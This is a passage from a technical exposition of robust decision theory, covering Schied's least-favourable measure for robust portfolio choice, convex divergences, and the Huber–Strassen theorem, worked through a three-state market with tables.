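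Montiel Olea and Zubova apply a randomised variant to the bounded normal mean, replacing the exact risk at each grid point with the loss from a single simulated measurement. For $m$ between 1 and 4, the maximum risk of their estimates is about 6% to 18% below that of the best linear estimate. In theory, the improvement can be at most 20%. The computation took 45 seconds on a personal computer at $m=1.6$, where the improvement was largest, and about two hours at $m=3$.

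Whatever the method, the inequality between the lower and upper values provides a check that does not depend on how anyone found the answer. In terms of risk, for any prior $\pi$ and any rule $d$,

$$\min_{d'} r(\pi,d')\;\le\;\text{minimax risk}\;\le\;\max_\theta R(\theta,d).$$

Suppose the researcher had tried only the uniform prior for the 16 trials. Its Bayes risk is 0.0093, and its Bayes estimate, $(k+1)/18$, has a maximum risk of 0.0123. The minimax risk lies between these two numbers, so the estimate's maximum risk is at most 0.0031 above the lowest possible. With Beta(2,2), both bounds equal 0.01, so no estimate has a lower maximum risk. An algorithm can compute the two bounds as it runs and stop once they are close enough, usually long before the $T$ rounds are over.

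A computed upper bound is reliable only if no higher risk lies between the grid points. *Exact Global Minimax Risk near Nonidentification* (2026) addresses this for a normal mean $\theta$ between 0 and $z$ by proving that the risk of any estimate with values in that interval changes with $\theta$ at a rate of at most $2z+z^2\sqrt{2/\pi}$. For $z=2$ this bound is about 7.2, so on a grid with spacing 0.001 the true maximum exceeds the highest computed risk by at most 0.0036. Adding this margin and a bound on the numerical integration error turns the computed values into a proven interval for the minimax risk.

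## One measure for every utility function: the stochastic dominance condition

A prior computed by these methods applies to only one problem, whereas the universal measure in Schied's theorem works for every risk-averse investor in a complete market. The condition that defines this measure comes from robust statistics, where Huber and Strassen studied how to test two hypotheses that are each known only approximately (*Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, 1973).

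The market with three states, where $P^*=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, can serve as the example throughout. The investor's best estimate, $P$, gives each state a probability of 1/3, but the investor doesn't fully trust it and takes seriously every measure that gives no state a probability above 5/12, which is 5/4 of the estimate. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, no state then has a probability below 1/6. The budget is 1, so holding cash pays 1 in every state.

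### The definition

Take a candidate $Q_0$ from the set and compute its price ratio in each state, $\pi(\omega)=P^*(\omega)/Q_0(\omega)$. (The letter $\pi$ stood for a prior in the statistical problems. From here on it is the price ratio.) Schied calls $Q_0$ a least-favourable measure with respect to $P^*$ if

$$Q_0[\pi\le t]\;=\;\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} Q[\pi\le t]\qquad\text{for every } t>0.$$

A claim on a state with a low price ratio costs little relative to the state's probability. The definition requires that, for every cut-off $t$, no measure in the set gives the states with a ratio of at most $t$ a lower probability than $Q_0$ does.

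The direction of dominance is easy to get backwards. Low values of $\pi$ are least probable under $Q_0$, so $\pi$ is stochastically *largest* under $Q_0$, and its inverse, the likelihood ratio $dQ_0/dP^*$, is stochastically *smallest*. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (Bernard, Junike and colleagues, 2022) states the definition in terms of the likelihood ratio and extends it to weaker orderings such as second-order dominance.

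In the example, the least-favourable measure is $Q_0=(5/12,\ 0.35,\ 7/30)$, which is as close to the prices as the cap allows. $P^*$ assigns the bad state 0.5, which exceeds the cap, so $Q_0$ assigns it 5/12 and divides the remaining 7/12 between the other two states in proportion to their prices, 3 to 2.

| State | State price | $Q_0$ | Price ratio π |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.5 | 5/12 | 6/5 |
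| middling | 0.3 | 0.35 | 6/7 |
| good | 0.2 | 7/30 | 6/7 |

The collection of states is empty if $t$ is below 6/7 and contains every state if $t$ is at least 6/5, so only the values of $t$ in between need checking. For those values, it consists of the middling and good states, which have a joint probability of 7/12 under $Q_0$. No member of the set gives them a lower probability, because none gives the bad state more than 5/12.

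The price ratio in the definition depends on the candidate and stays fixed as $Q$ varies over the set. For the best estimate $P$, the ratios are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. At $t=0.6$ the collection contains only the good state. $P$ fails because it gives that state probability 1/3, while other members of the set give it as little as 1/6.

The candidate $G=(5/12,5/12,1/6)$ is the most pessimistic measure in the set, in the sense that it is the worst case for any payoff that rises from the bad state to the good one. It can still lead to a bad guarantee, because an investor who believes it takes a new bet for which $G$ is not the worst case. The price ratios under $G$ are 1.2, 0.72 and 1.2, so the middling state is the cheapest relative to its probability. An investor with logarithmic utility who believed $G$ would bet on that state and buy payoffs of 5/6, 25/18 and 5/6. But other members of the set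 give the middling state a probability of only 1/6, and the expected utility of this plan is then −0.097, while cash would give $\ln 1=0$.

Bernard and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is often easier to check. When the states are the possible prices of a share, a measure is least favourable if it makes the share price stochastically smallest and its likelihood ratio rises with the share price. The cautious prior, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), meets both requirements when the only alternatives are the hopeful prior, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and mixtures of the two. It gives less weight to high states, and its likelihood ratios are 0.6, 1.33 and 1.5. $G$ meets the first requirement but not the second. The condition isn't necessary, because in the example with the cap, $Q_0$ is least favourable even though $G$ makes high states less likely than $Q_0$ does.

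### What the theorem assumes

Schied's theorem has three main assumptions:

- The market is complete, and the investor's final wealth cannot be negative.
- The utility function is increasing and strictly concave.
- The set contains a least-favourable measure $Q_0$ that is equivalent to $P^*$, meaning that the two measures agree on which events are impossible.

Under these assumptions, a payoff solves the robust problem if and only if it solves the ordinary problem under $Q_0$. For every budget $w$, the two problems also have the same value,

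$$\sup_{X}\ \inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[U(X)]\;=\;\sup_{X}\ E_{Q_0}[U(X)],$$

where $X$ ranges over all payoffs that cost at most $w$. The values agree even if neither problem has a solution. The theorem covers investors who trade continuously as well as those who trade at fixed dates. In a complete market both can reach any affordable payoff by trading, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing final wealth.

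Schied also requires that an event have probability zero under $P^*$ exactly when it has probability zero under every member of the set. If an event had a price of zero but positive probability under some member, the investor could buy unlimited claims on it for nothing. If it had a positive price but zero probability under every member, a claim on it would be worthless to the investor. An event may still have probability zero under one member and positive probability under another.

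If the set is convex and closed, the equivalence of $Q_0$ and $P^*$ follows from the definition. If $Q_0$ gave probability zero to an event with a positive price, the price ratio would be infinite on that event, and $Q_0[\pi<\infty]$ would equal 1. But a convex and closed set of this kind contains some $Q_1$ equivalent to $P^*$, which gives the event a positive probability, so $Q_1[\pi<\infty]$ is below 1. For large enough $t$, $Q_1[\pi\le t]$ is then below $Q_0[\pi\le t]$, which contradicts the definition.

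### Why the ordinary optimum is also the robust one

Suppose first that the ordinary problem under $Q_0$ has a solution, $X_0$. The proof then takes three steps.

1. *The payoff $X_0$ is a decreasing function of $\pi$.* One more unit of payoff in state $\omega$ costs $P^*(\omega)$ and adds $Q_0(\omega)\,U'(X_0(\omega))$ to expected utility. At the optimum, the last unit of money must achieve the same in every state, so $U'(X_0)=y\pi$ for some constant $y$. Since $U'$ is decreasing, a higher price ratio goes with a lower payoff. For logarithmic utility the condition is $1/X_0=y\pi$, and the budget of 1 gives $y=1$. The payoffs are therefore $1/\pi$, or 5/6, 7/6 and 7/6.

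2. *The measure $Q_0$ is the worst case for $X_0$.* The utility $U(X_0)$ is also a decreasing function of $\pi$. Every such function is a constant plus a sum (or a limit of sums) of steps, each of which adds a fixed amount whenever $\pi$ is at most some $t$. By definition, $Q_0$ gives each step its lowest probability, so it also gives the whole function its lowest expectation. In the example, there is a single step:

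$$E_Q[\ln X_0]=\ln\tfrac56+\ln\tfrac75\cdot Q[\pi\le\tfrac67]\approx-0.182+0.336\;Q[\text{middling or good}].$$

 The lowest probability in the set is 7/12, and the worst-case utility is 0.014.

3. *No other payoff has a higher robust value.* For every affordable $X$,

$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_Q[U(X)]\;\le\;E_{Q_0}[U(X)]\;\le\;E_{Q_0}[U(X_0)]\;=\;\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_Q[U(X_0)].$$

 This is the saddle-point argument again, with step 2 supplying the equality at the end.

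Strict concavity makes the second inequality strict unless $X$ equals $X_0$, so $X_0$ is the only robust choice. The proof doesn't need a minimax theorem, or even a convex set, because the dominance condition directly gives the inequality that a minimax theorem would otherwise provide.

An investor with logarithmic utility who trusts $P$ would buy payoffs of 2/3, 10/9 and 5/3. These payoffs have an expected utility of 0.070 under $P$, but −0.040 under $G$, their worst case. That worst case is equivalent to a sure amount of 0.961, which is less than the investor would have by holding cash. The robust investor's worst case is equivalent to 1.014, slightly more than cash. If the estimate $P$ is right, however, the robust plan has an expected utility of 0.042 instead of 0.070.

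Without strict concavity, ties can occur, as they did in the bets on a coin, and the "if and only if" in the theorem can fail. A risk-neutral investor who believes $Q_0$ puts all the money in the middling and good states, where the price ratio is 6/7, and doesn't care how it is split between them. Buying 5 units in the good state has an expected payoff of 7/6 under $Q_0$, and so does buying 2 units in each of the two states. Buying in both states guarantees an expected payoff of 7/6, but buying only in the good state guarantees just 5/6, because the good state's probability may be as low as 1/6.

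### Other utility functions and budgets

With the utility function $U(x)=\sqrt x$, the condition in step 1 becomes $1/(2\sqrt{X_0})=y\pi$, so $X_0$ is proportional to $1/\pi^2$. The budget then gives payoffs of 25/37, 49/37 and 49/37. These are again decreasing in $\pi$, and step 2 applies without any change. The worst-case utility is $\sqrt{37}/6$, or about 1.014, and every measure in the set that gives the bad state 5/12 attains it. (In units of money this is 1.028. That the first figure matches the sure amount for logarithmic utility is a coincidence of rounding.)

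Both functions belong to the family with constant relative risk aversion, for which $U'(x)=x^{-\gamma}$ up to a constant factor. A higher $\gamma$ means more aversion to risk. The table adds a much more cautious investor with $\gamma=5$ and gives each worst case as an equivalent sure amount.

| Utility | Payoff in bad state | Payoff in middling and good states | Worst case of this plan | Worst case of the plan based on $P$ |
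|---|---|---|---|---|
| square root (γ = 1/2) | 0.676 | 1.324 | 1.028 | 0.904 |
| logarithm (γ = 1) | 0.833 | 1.167 | 1.014 | 0.961 |
| γ = 5 | 0.966 | 1.034 | 1.003 | 0.994 |

All three investors bet against the bad state and treat the other two alike, because $\pi$ is the same in both. Under $P$ they would also bet on the good state against the middling one. The robust investor never makes that bet here, because the set contains measures under which it is unattractive.

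A larger budget scales up the payoffs in this family. With other utility functions, a richer investor may divide the budget differently, but the payoffs are still a decreasing function of $\pi$, and $Q_0$ is still their worst case.

### When there is no best payoff

In a market with infinitely many states, an investor may have no best plan because every plan can be improved slightly. Step 1 describes an optimum, so it doesn't apply in that case. Schied's full proof avoids the problem by starting from an arbitrary affordable payoff $X$ and rearranging it.

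The rearrangement keeps the distribution of $X$ under $Q_0$ but hands out the amounts in a new order, with the largest going to the states with the lowest price ratio. If several states share a ratio, each gets the average of the amounts that fall to them. The result is a decreasing function of the price ratio, $f(\pi)$, with three useful properties:

- It costs no more than $X$. The price of $X$ is $E_{Q_0}[\pi X]$, and by the Hardy–Littlewood inequality the expectation of a product is lowest when the two factors run in opposite orders.
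- Its expected utility under $Q_0$ is at least that of $X$. Reordering leaves the distribution unchanged, and averaging cannot hurt someone with a concave utility.
- Its robust value equals its expected utility under $Q_0$, by step 2.

Therefore

$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_Q[U(X)]\le E_{Q_0}[U(X)]\le E_{Q_0}[U(f(\pi))]=\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_Q[U(f(\pi))].$$

Every payoff has an affordable replacement that is at least as good under both criteria and decreasing in $\pi$. The criteria coincide on decreasing payoffs, so the two problems have the same value. They also have the same solutions, if any, because strict concavity implies that every solution of either problem is a decreasing function of $\pi$.

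For example, a payoff of 4/3 in the bad state and 2/3 in the others costs 1 and insures the investor against the bad state. Under $Q_0$ it pays 4/3 with probability 5/12. The rearrangement moves the 4/3 to the middling and good states, which have a combined probability of 7/12. It pays 4/3 on five sevenths of that probability and 2/3 on the rest, for an average of 8/7. The new payoff is 2/3 in the bad state and 8/7 in the others. It costs 0.905, and with logarithmic utility its robust value is −0.091, compared with −0.290 for the original.

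The payoff based on $P$, (2/3, 10/9, 5/3), is already in the right order. But the middling and good states have the same price ratio under $Q_0$, so the rearrangement replaces both amounts with their weighted average, 4/3. The cost stays at 1, and the robust value rises from −0.040 to −0.001. Reducing the remaining bet to its optimal size raises the robust value further, to 0.014.

In finance, the idea of reordering a payoff to make it cheaper goes back at least to 1988, when Philip Dybvig asked for the cheapest payoff with a given distribution, assuming known probabilities. Bernard and colleagues recount that a payoff is the cheapest with its distribution exactly when it is decreasing in the price ratio. By Schied's theorem, such payoffs also have $Q_0$ as their worst case.

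### The measure closest to the prices

The description of $Q_0$ as the measure that stays as close to the prices as the cap allows has an exact meaning. For a convex function $\Phi$, the corresponding convex divergence of $Q$ from $P^*$ is

$$I_\Phi(Q)=E_{P^*}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\right)\right].$$

Convex divergences include relative entropy, with $\Phi(x)=x\ln x$, the chi-square divergence, with $\Phi(x)=(x-1)^2$, and total variation, with $\Phi(x)=\tfrac12|x-1|$. Schied proves that if a measure $Q_0$ in a convex set is equivalent to $P^*$, then it is least favourable if and only if it minimises every convex divergence that is not infinite on the whole set. The result is a variant of a theorem by Huber and Strassen.

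To see that a least-favourable measure passes this test, recall that a convex function lies above its tangents, so that $\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)\ge\Phi'(a)(b-a)$. Let $b$ be $dQ/dP^*$ and let $a$ be $dQ_0/dP^*$, which is $1/\pi$. Taking expectations under $P^*$ gives

$$I_\Phi(Q)-I_\Phi(Q_0)\;\ge\;E_Q[\Phi'(1/\pi)]-E_{Q_0}[\Phi'(1/\pi)].$$

Since $\Phi'$ is increasing, $\Phi'(1/\pi)$ is a decreasing function of $\pi$. The right side is therefore never negative.

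The other direction uses a first-order condition. Suppose that $Q_0$ minimises every convex divergence, and let $f$ be any bounded decreasing function. The function $\Phi(x)=\int_1^x f(1/s)\,ds$ is convex, because $f(1/s)$ increases with $s$. Now move a small distance $\varepsilon$ from $Q_0$ towards another member $Q$, to $(1-\varepsilon)Q_0+\varepsilon Q$. The divergence changes at the initial rate

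$$E_Q[f(\pi)]-E_{Q_0}[f(\pi)].$$

This rate cannot be negative at a minimum, so $Q_0$ gives every decreasing function of $\pi$ its lowest expectation. Taking the function that equals 1 up to $t$ and 0 above $t$ gives the definition.

The second direction works only if the set includes mixtures of its measures. Suppose three states each have a price of 1/3 and the set contains just two measures, (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The first is closer to the prices by every convex divergence. But it isn't least favourable, because it gives 0.4 to the first state, which has the lowest price relative to its probability under that measure, while the second measure gives that state only 0.2. Once the set includes mixtures, some of them, such as (0.34, 0.305, 0.355), are closer to the prices than either measure.

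Divergences matter for investment because they measure how much an investor can gain from disagreeing with the market. With a budget of 1, the best expected logarithmic utility for someone who believes $Q$ is exactly the relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to $P^*$, a fact that Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, uses to read relative entropy as a growth rate. For the square root, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

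$$E_Q[\sqrt X]=E_{P^*}\!\left[\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\sqrt X\right]\le\sqrt{E_{P^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP^*}\right)^{2}\right]E_{P^*}[X]}\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence, and the best payoff attains the bound. Each of these utility functions thus has its own divergence, and the problem-specific least-favourable prior minimises that one. A universal measure has to minimise all of them.

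| Measure | Relative entropy (best log utility) | Chi-square | Best square-root utility | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_0$ | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.014 | 0.083 |
| $G$ | 0.031 | 0.065 | 1.032 | 0.117 |
| $P$ | 0.070 | 0.148 | 1.072 | 0.167 |

In statistics, the same property makes two hypotheses as hard as possible to tell apart. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) gives a different intuition for each criterion. Under stochastic dominance, the least-favourable distributions maximise the error probabilities of a test, while under the divergence criterion they are as similar as possible. The last column of the table connects these intuitions. Suppose a statistician sees one state and must guess whether $P^*$ or $Q$ generated it. The lowest possible sum of the two error probabilities is 1 minus the total variation distance between $P^*$ and $Q$, which is 0.917 if $Q$ is $Q_0$, 0.883 if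 it is $G$ and 0.833 if it is $P$.

It is enough to check a family of convex functions with one parameter instead of every convex function. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) explain in *Minimax Robust Detection* that any divergence with a twice differentiable $\Phi$ is a mixture of total-variation distances in which one of the two distributions carries a weight $\lambda$. A measure that minimises the weighted distance for every $\lambda$ therefore minimises all these divergences. The weight plays the same role as the cut-off $t$ in Schied's definition. In testing, it reflects how serious one kind of error is compared with the other, and distributions that minimise the distance at every weight are least favourable however the errors are weighted and for any number of independent observations. Fauß and colleagues add that minimax tests can exist without such distributions, although these tests are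 much harder to design. Similarly, a robust investment problem can have a least-favourable prior for one utility function even when no single measure is least favourable for all of them.

### Uniqueness, and how to look for the measure

At most one least-favourable measure can be equivalent to $P^*$. If $\Phi$ is strictly convex, the tangent inequality is strict wherever $dQ/dP^*$ and $dQ_0/dP^*$ differ. A least-favourable measure then has a strictly lower divergence than every other member of the set, and only one measure can satisfy this. Schied notes that there may be several least-favourable measures if they need not be equivalent to $P^*$.

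This suggests a practical two-stage search of a convex set when the number of states is finite. The first stage minimises a strictly convex divergence, such as the chi-square divergence. A universal measure would also minimise this divergence, so the minimiser is the only candidate. The second stage computes the candidate's price ratios and checks the definition at each of their values. If the candidate fails at any of them, the set contains no universal measure equivalent to $P^*$. Total variation would be a poor choice for the first stage because it isn't strictly convex. In the example, (5/12, 0.38, 0.203) and $Q_0$ are both at distance 1/12 from the prices, but (5/12, 0.38, 0.203) isn't least favourable.

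Sets defined by a cap of this kind pass the second stage whatever the prices. Their upper probabilities are 2-alternating, so Huber and Strassen's theorem guarantees a least-favourable measure.

### No weaker condition would do

Schied's condition is also necessary. If a measure in the set gives the right robust choice and value for every utility function and every budget, it must satisfy the definition. Föllmer and colleagues state this converse, and Schied proves it in his lecture notes *Risk measures and robust optimization problems* (2006).

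The proof derives the definition separately for each cut-off $t$. Consider an investor with utility $\min(x,1)$, who values money up to 1 and is indifferent to anything beyond. A budget of $P^*[\pi\le t]$ is exactly enough for this investor to buy a claim that pays 1 whenever $\pi\le t$. If the investor believes $Q_0$, this is the best purchase, because it covers the states with the most probability per unit of money. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test of a given size. The claim's expected utility is $Q_0[\pi\le t]$, and its robust value is the lowest $Q[\pi\le t]$ over all $Q$ in the set. If the robust problem is equivalent to the ordinary one under $Q_0$, the two numbers must be equal.

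The function $\min(x,1)$ isn't strictly concave, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it directly. The lecture notes approximate it by bounded, smooth and strictly concave utility functions and pass to the limit. The converse therefore needs only bounded, continuously differentiable utilities. A single budget is also enough, since multiplying the budget by a constant has the same effect as rescaling the argument of the utility function.

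A failure at one cut-off can lead to a bad decision, as the best estimate $P$ shows. $P$ fails at $t=0.6$, where the collection of bargains is the good state alone and the budget is 0.2. An investor with belief $P$ and utility $\min(x,1)$ spends this budget on one unit in the good state. The purchase is worth 1/3 under $P$ but guarantees only 1/6. Buying 0.4 units in each of the middling and good states costs the same and guarantees 0.233. An investor with a smooth utility function close enough to $\min(x,1)$ would make much the same mistake.

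### When the investor takes no risk

If the set contains $P^*$ itself, then $Q_0=P^*$. The price ratio is 1 in every state, so every member of the set gives the event $\pi\le t$ the same probability, either 0 or 1, and the definition holds trivially. An investor who believes $P^*$ considers every claim fairly priced and has no reason to bet. The robust choice is therefore to hold cash. By Jensen's inequality, any payoff that costs at most $w$ satisfies

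$$\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[U(X)]\le E_{P^*}[U(X)]\le U(E_{P^*}[X])\le U(w),$$

and cash attains this bound.

In the example, $P^*$ enters the set when the cap on each state's probability reaches 1/2. The following table shows how an investor with logarithmic utility gradually takes less risk as the cap rises from 1/3, where the set contains only $P$.

| Cap | Least-favourable measure | Payoffs | Worst-case log utility |
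|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.667, 1.111, 1.667 | 0.070 |
| 3/8 | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 0.75, 1.25, 1.25 | 0.032 |
| 5/12 | (0.417, 0.35, 0.233) | 0.833, 1.167, 1.167 | 0.014 |
| 0.45 | (0.45, 0.33, 0.22) | 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.005 |
| 1/2 or more | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The investor stops betting on the good state against the middling one at a cap of 3/8, and stops betting against the bad state at 1/2. Any investor with a smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function would still take some risk at a cap just below 1/2, because the condition $U'(X_0)=y\pi$ requires different payoffs in states with different price ratios. An investor whose utility function has a kink at the initial wealth might hold only cash at a lower cap.

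Aboussalah finds the same threshold for a different set of priors, all measures whose relative entropy with respect to a reference model is at most some radius. In a finite market with one trading period, the investor holds no risky asset exactly when the radius reaches the smallest relative entropy of any pricing measure. With $P$ as the reference model and prices given by $P^*$, that radius would be 0.069. The result holds for every smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function. It doesn't require a complete market, because one pricing measure in the set is enough to rule out any worst-case gain from risky assets. Aboussalah credits the no-trade mechanism to earlier work, including a 1992 paper by James Dow and Sérgio Werlang.

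The same paper applies the idea to American shares, using market returns from 1926 to 2026 and a model in which only the average return is uncertain. The investor considers every average return in a 95% confidence interval plausible. If the interval includes an average return equal to that of cash, the set of plausible models contains the pricing measure and the investor owns no shares. With the historical ratio of average excess return to volatility, this would happen to an investor with 18.66 years of data or less.

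## When a least-favourable measure must exist: the Huber–Strassen theorem

Schied's theorem assumes that the set of priors contains a least-favourable measure. An investor can look for one by testing a candidate for each set of priors and each list of prices, but it helps to know in advance that one exists. The Huber–Strassen theorem gives conditions that guarantee this. It comes from the statistical problem of testing between two hypotheses, each of which is a set of distributions.

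### Testing one set of distributions against another

A statistical test uses data to decide between a null hypothesis and an alternative. It can fail by rejecting a true null (a false alarm) or by keeping a false one (a miss). The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, $Q_0$ for the null and $Q_1$ for the alternative, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test. Among all tests with a given false-alarm probability, the most powerful one rejects the null when the likelihood ratio $dQ_1/dQ_0$ exceeds a cut-off. (At the cut-off itself the test may have to randomise.)

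Now let the null be a set $\mathcal{P}_0$ and the alternative a set $\mathcal{P}_1$. A cautious statistician limits the highest false-alarm probability over $\mathcal{P}_0$ and then maximises the lowest power over $\mathcal{P}_1$. A least-favourable pair reduces this task to the simple one. It consists of a $Q_0$ in $\mathcal{P}_0$ and a $Q_1$ in $\mathcal{P}_1$ whose likelihood ratio $\lambda$ satisfies, for every cut-off $t$,

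$$P[\lambda>t]\le Q_0[\lambda>t]\ \text{ for all } P\in\mathcal{P}_0,\qquad P[\lambda>t]\ge Q_1[\lambda>t]\ \text{ for all } P\in\mathcal{P}_1.$$

At every cut-off, false alarms are most likely under $Q_0$ and power is lowest under $Q_1$. The Neyman–Pearson test between $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ is therefore also the best test between the two sets. Any other test that meets the false-alarm limit on all of $\mathcal{P}_0$ also meets it under $Q_0$, so by the lemma it has no more power under $Q_1$ and cannot guarantee more power over $\mathcal{P}_1$. Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, compares this to winning over the hardliner of each party, which convinces the rest of the party too.

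For example, suppose a measurement has a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean lies between 0 and 1 under the null and between 2 and 3 under the alternative. The least-favourable pair consists of the distributions with means 1 and 2. Their likelihood ratio rises with the measurement, so the test rejects the null when the measurement is large. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the cut-off is 2.645 and the power is at least 26%. The same pair is least favourable for every other limit. For several independent measurements, the products of the two distributions again form a least-favourable pair.

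The Huber–Strassen theorem of 1973 combines two earlier lines of work. In 1965 Huber studied hypotheses under which a small fraction of the data can come from any source. According to Augustin, he guessed the least-favourable pair. The resulting test clips the likelihood ratio of each observation from above and below, so a few bad observations cannot dominate the evidence. Strassen proved an existence theorem for finite spaces in 1964 and recognised a year later that a weaker assumption was enough.

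### From hypotheses to prices

The investor's problem is the case where the null is the set of priors $\mathcal{Q}$ and the alternative is the single measure $P^*$. The condition on the alternative then holds trivially. The likelihood ratio of $P^*$ to $Q_0$ is the price ratio $\pi$, so the condition on the null becomes $Q[\pi>t]\le Q_0[\pi>t]$ for every $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$. Taking complements gives Schied's definition.

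The statistician and the investor therefore need the same measure. The test keeps the null in the states where $\pi$ is low, which are the states where the investor buys most. The price of a claim that pays in those states equals the test's probability of a miss, and the claim's lowest probability of paying is 1 minus the test's highest probability of a false alarm.

The correspondence is even closer in a recent branch of statistics that measures evidence by betting. An e-value against $P^*$ is a non-negative statistic whose expectation under $P^*$ is at most 1, and a large value is evidence against $P^*$. For the investor, it is a payoff that costs at most 1. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes recent work proving that least-favourable pairs yield log-optimal e-values. In the three-state market with a cap of 5/12, the log-optimal e-value against $P^*$ is $1/\pi$,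 or (5/6, 7/6, 7/6), which is exactly the payoff that the robust investor with logarithmic utility buys.

### The three conditions

Let $u(A)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}Q(A)$ be the upper probability of an event $A$. In the form that Schied uses, the Huber–Strassen theorem guarantees that $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a least-favourable measure against every probability measure $P^*$ if three conditions hold:

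- **Core.** The set contains every probability measure $Q$ with $Q(A)\le u(A)$ for all events $A$.
- **2-alternating.** For all events $A$ and $B$, $u(A\cup B)+u(A\cap B)\le u(A)+u(B)$.
- **Compactness.** The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is compact for a suitable topology on the states, one that comes from a complete and separable metric and generates the same events.

The *core* condition means that the upper probabilities of events describe the set completely. The cautious prior (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the hopeful prior (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and their mixtures form a set that doesn't meet this condition, because its upper probabilities allow every measure with a first entry between 0.2 and 0.3, a second between 0.3 and 0.4 and a third between 0.3 and 0.5. If all three state prices are 1/3, this larger set has the least-favourable measure (0.3, 0.35, 0.35). That measure isn't a mixture of the two priors, and the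 original set has no least-favourable measure at these prices.

A least-favourable measure remains least favourable when the set is enlarged to its core, because the definition depends only on the lowest probabilities of events, which the enlargement doesn't change. At the original prices, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the cautious prior is least favourable in both sets. The core condition also makes the set convex and closed, so $Q_0$ must be equivalent to $P^*$, as Schied's theorem requires.

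The *2-alternating* condition is a form of diminishing returns, in which adding states to an event raises its upper probability by no more than adding them to a smaller event within it. For the set of distributions that give each state at most 5/4 of its probability under the estimate $P$, the upper probability is $u(A)=\min(\tfrac54P(A),1)$, a concave function of $P(A)$. Since $P(A\cup B)$ and $P(A\cap B)$ have the same sum as $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ but are at least as far apart, concavity gives $u(A\cup B)+u(A\cap B)\le u(A)+u(B)$. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this concavity to prove that least-favourable distributions exist for sets with such a cap.

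Sets of this kind also arise when a model narrows down the outcome without assigning probabilities to the remaining possibilities, as in Ellsberg's urn, where 60 balls are black or yellow in unknown proportion. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) applies the Huber–Strassen theory to economic models that predict only a set of outcomes. The lower probabilities in these models are belief functions, so the upper probabilities are 2-alternating.

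With three states, every upper probability is 2-alternating, so a failure needs at least four. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins that may be linked in an unknown way. Each coin shows heads with probability 1/2, but the chance of two heads can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Let $A$ be heads on the first coin and $B$ heads on the second. Then

$$u(A\cup B)+u(A\cap B)=1+\tfrac12\;>\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12=u(A)+u(B).$$

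Two heads have probability 1/2 only if the coins always agree, and at least one head is certain only if they always differ. So no single measure gives both events their highest probability, even though one event contains the other. Under the 2-alternating condition on a finite space, for any nested sequence of events, some member of the core gives every event in the sequence its highest probability. A least-favourable measure must do this for the events $\{\pi>t\}$.

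*Compactness* matters only when there are infinitely many states. If 1% of the probability can lie anywhere on the real line, the event that the outcome exceeds $n$ has an upper probability of at least 1% for every $n$, even though these events shrink to the empty set as $n$ grows. Compactness therefore fails, and the original theorem did not cover Huber's contamination sets on the line.

Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, fixed this simply by changing the topology. If the states are the whole numbers, we can place the number 1 at the point 0 and the numbers 2, 3, 4, and so on at 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on. The space is then compact and has the same events as before. Every infinite closed set contains the number 1, so a shrinking sequence of closed sets can have an empty intersection only if one of the sets is empty. A similar rearrangement works for the real line.

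This extends the statistical theorem, but it does not always extend Schied's theorem for investors. Föllmer and colleagues note that on infinite spaces, contamination sets contain measures that give positive probability to events that are impossible under the market model, and Schied's theorem excludes such sets. Sets with a capped density do not have this problem. Bednarski (1981), in *On Solutions of Minimax Test Problems for Special Capacities*, points out that they are compact and that their members give probability zero to every event that is impossible under the central measure.

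### How the construction works

For each $t>0$, find the event $A_t$ that minimises

$$w_t(A)=t\,u(A)-P^*(A).$$

Adding 1 gives $t\,u(A)+P^*(A^c)$. For a test that rejects the null on $A$, this is $t$ times the highest false-alarm probability plus the probability of a miss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ had only one member $Q$, each state in $A$ would contribute $tQ(\omega)-P^*(\omega)$, and the smallest minimising event would contain exactly the states with a price ratio above $t$. Huber and Strassen turn this around and use the minimising events to define the price ratio:

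$$\pi(\omega)=\inf\{t:\omega\notin A_t\},\qquad dQ_0=\frac{1}{\pi}\,dP^*.$$

They call $\pi$ the Radon–Nikodym derivative of $P^*$ with respect to $u$, because it equals the usual density when the set has only one member.

In the example with three states and a cap of 5/12, $u$ is 5/12 for one state, 5/6 for two and 1 for all three. Among events with the same number of states, the most expensive one has the lowest $w_t$, so only four events can minimise $w_t$.

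| Event | $u(A)$ | $P^*(A)$ | $w_t$ at t = 0.8 | t = 1 | t = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| bad | 5/12 | 0.5 | −0.167 | **−0.083** | 0.042 |
| bad or middling | 5/6 | 0.8 | −0.133 | 0.033 | 0.283 |
| all | 1 | 1 | **−0.200** | 0 | 0.300 |

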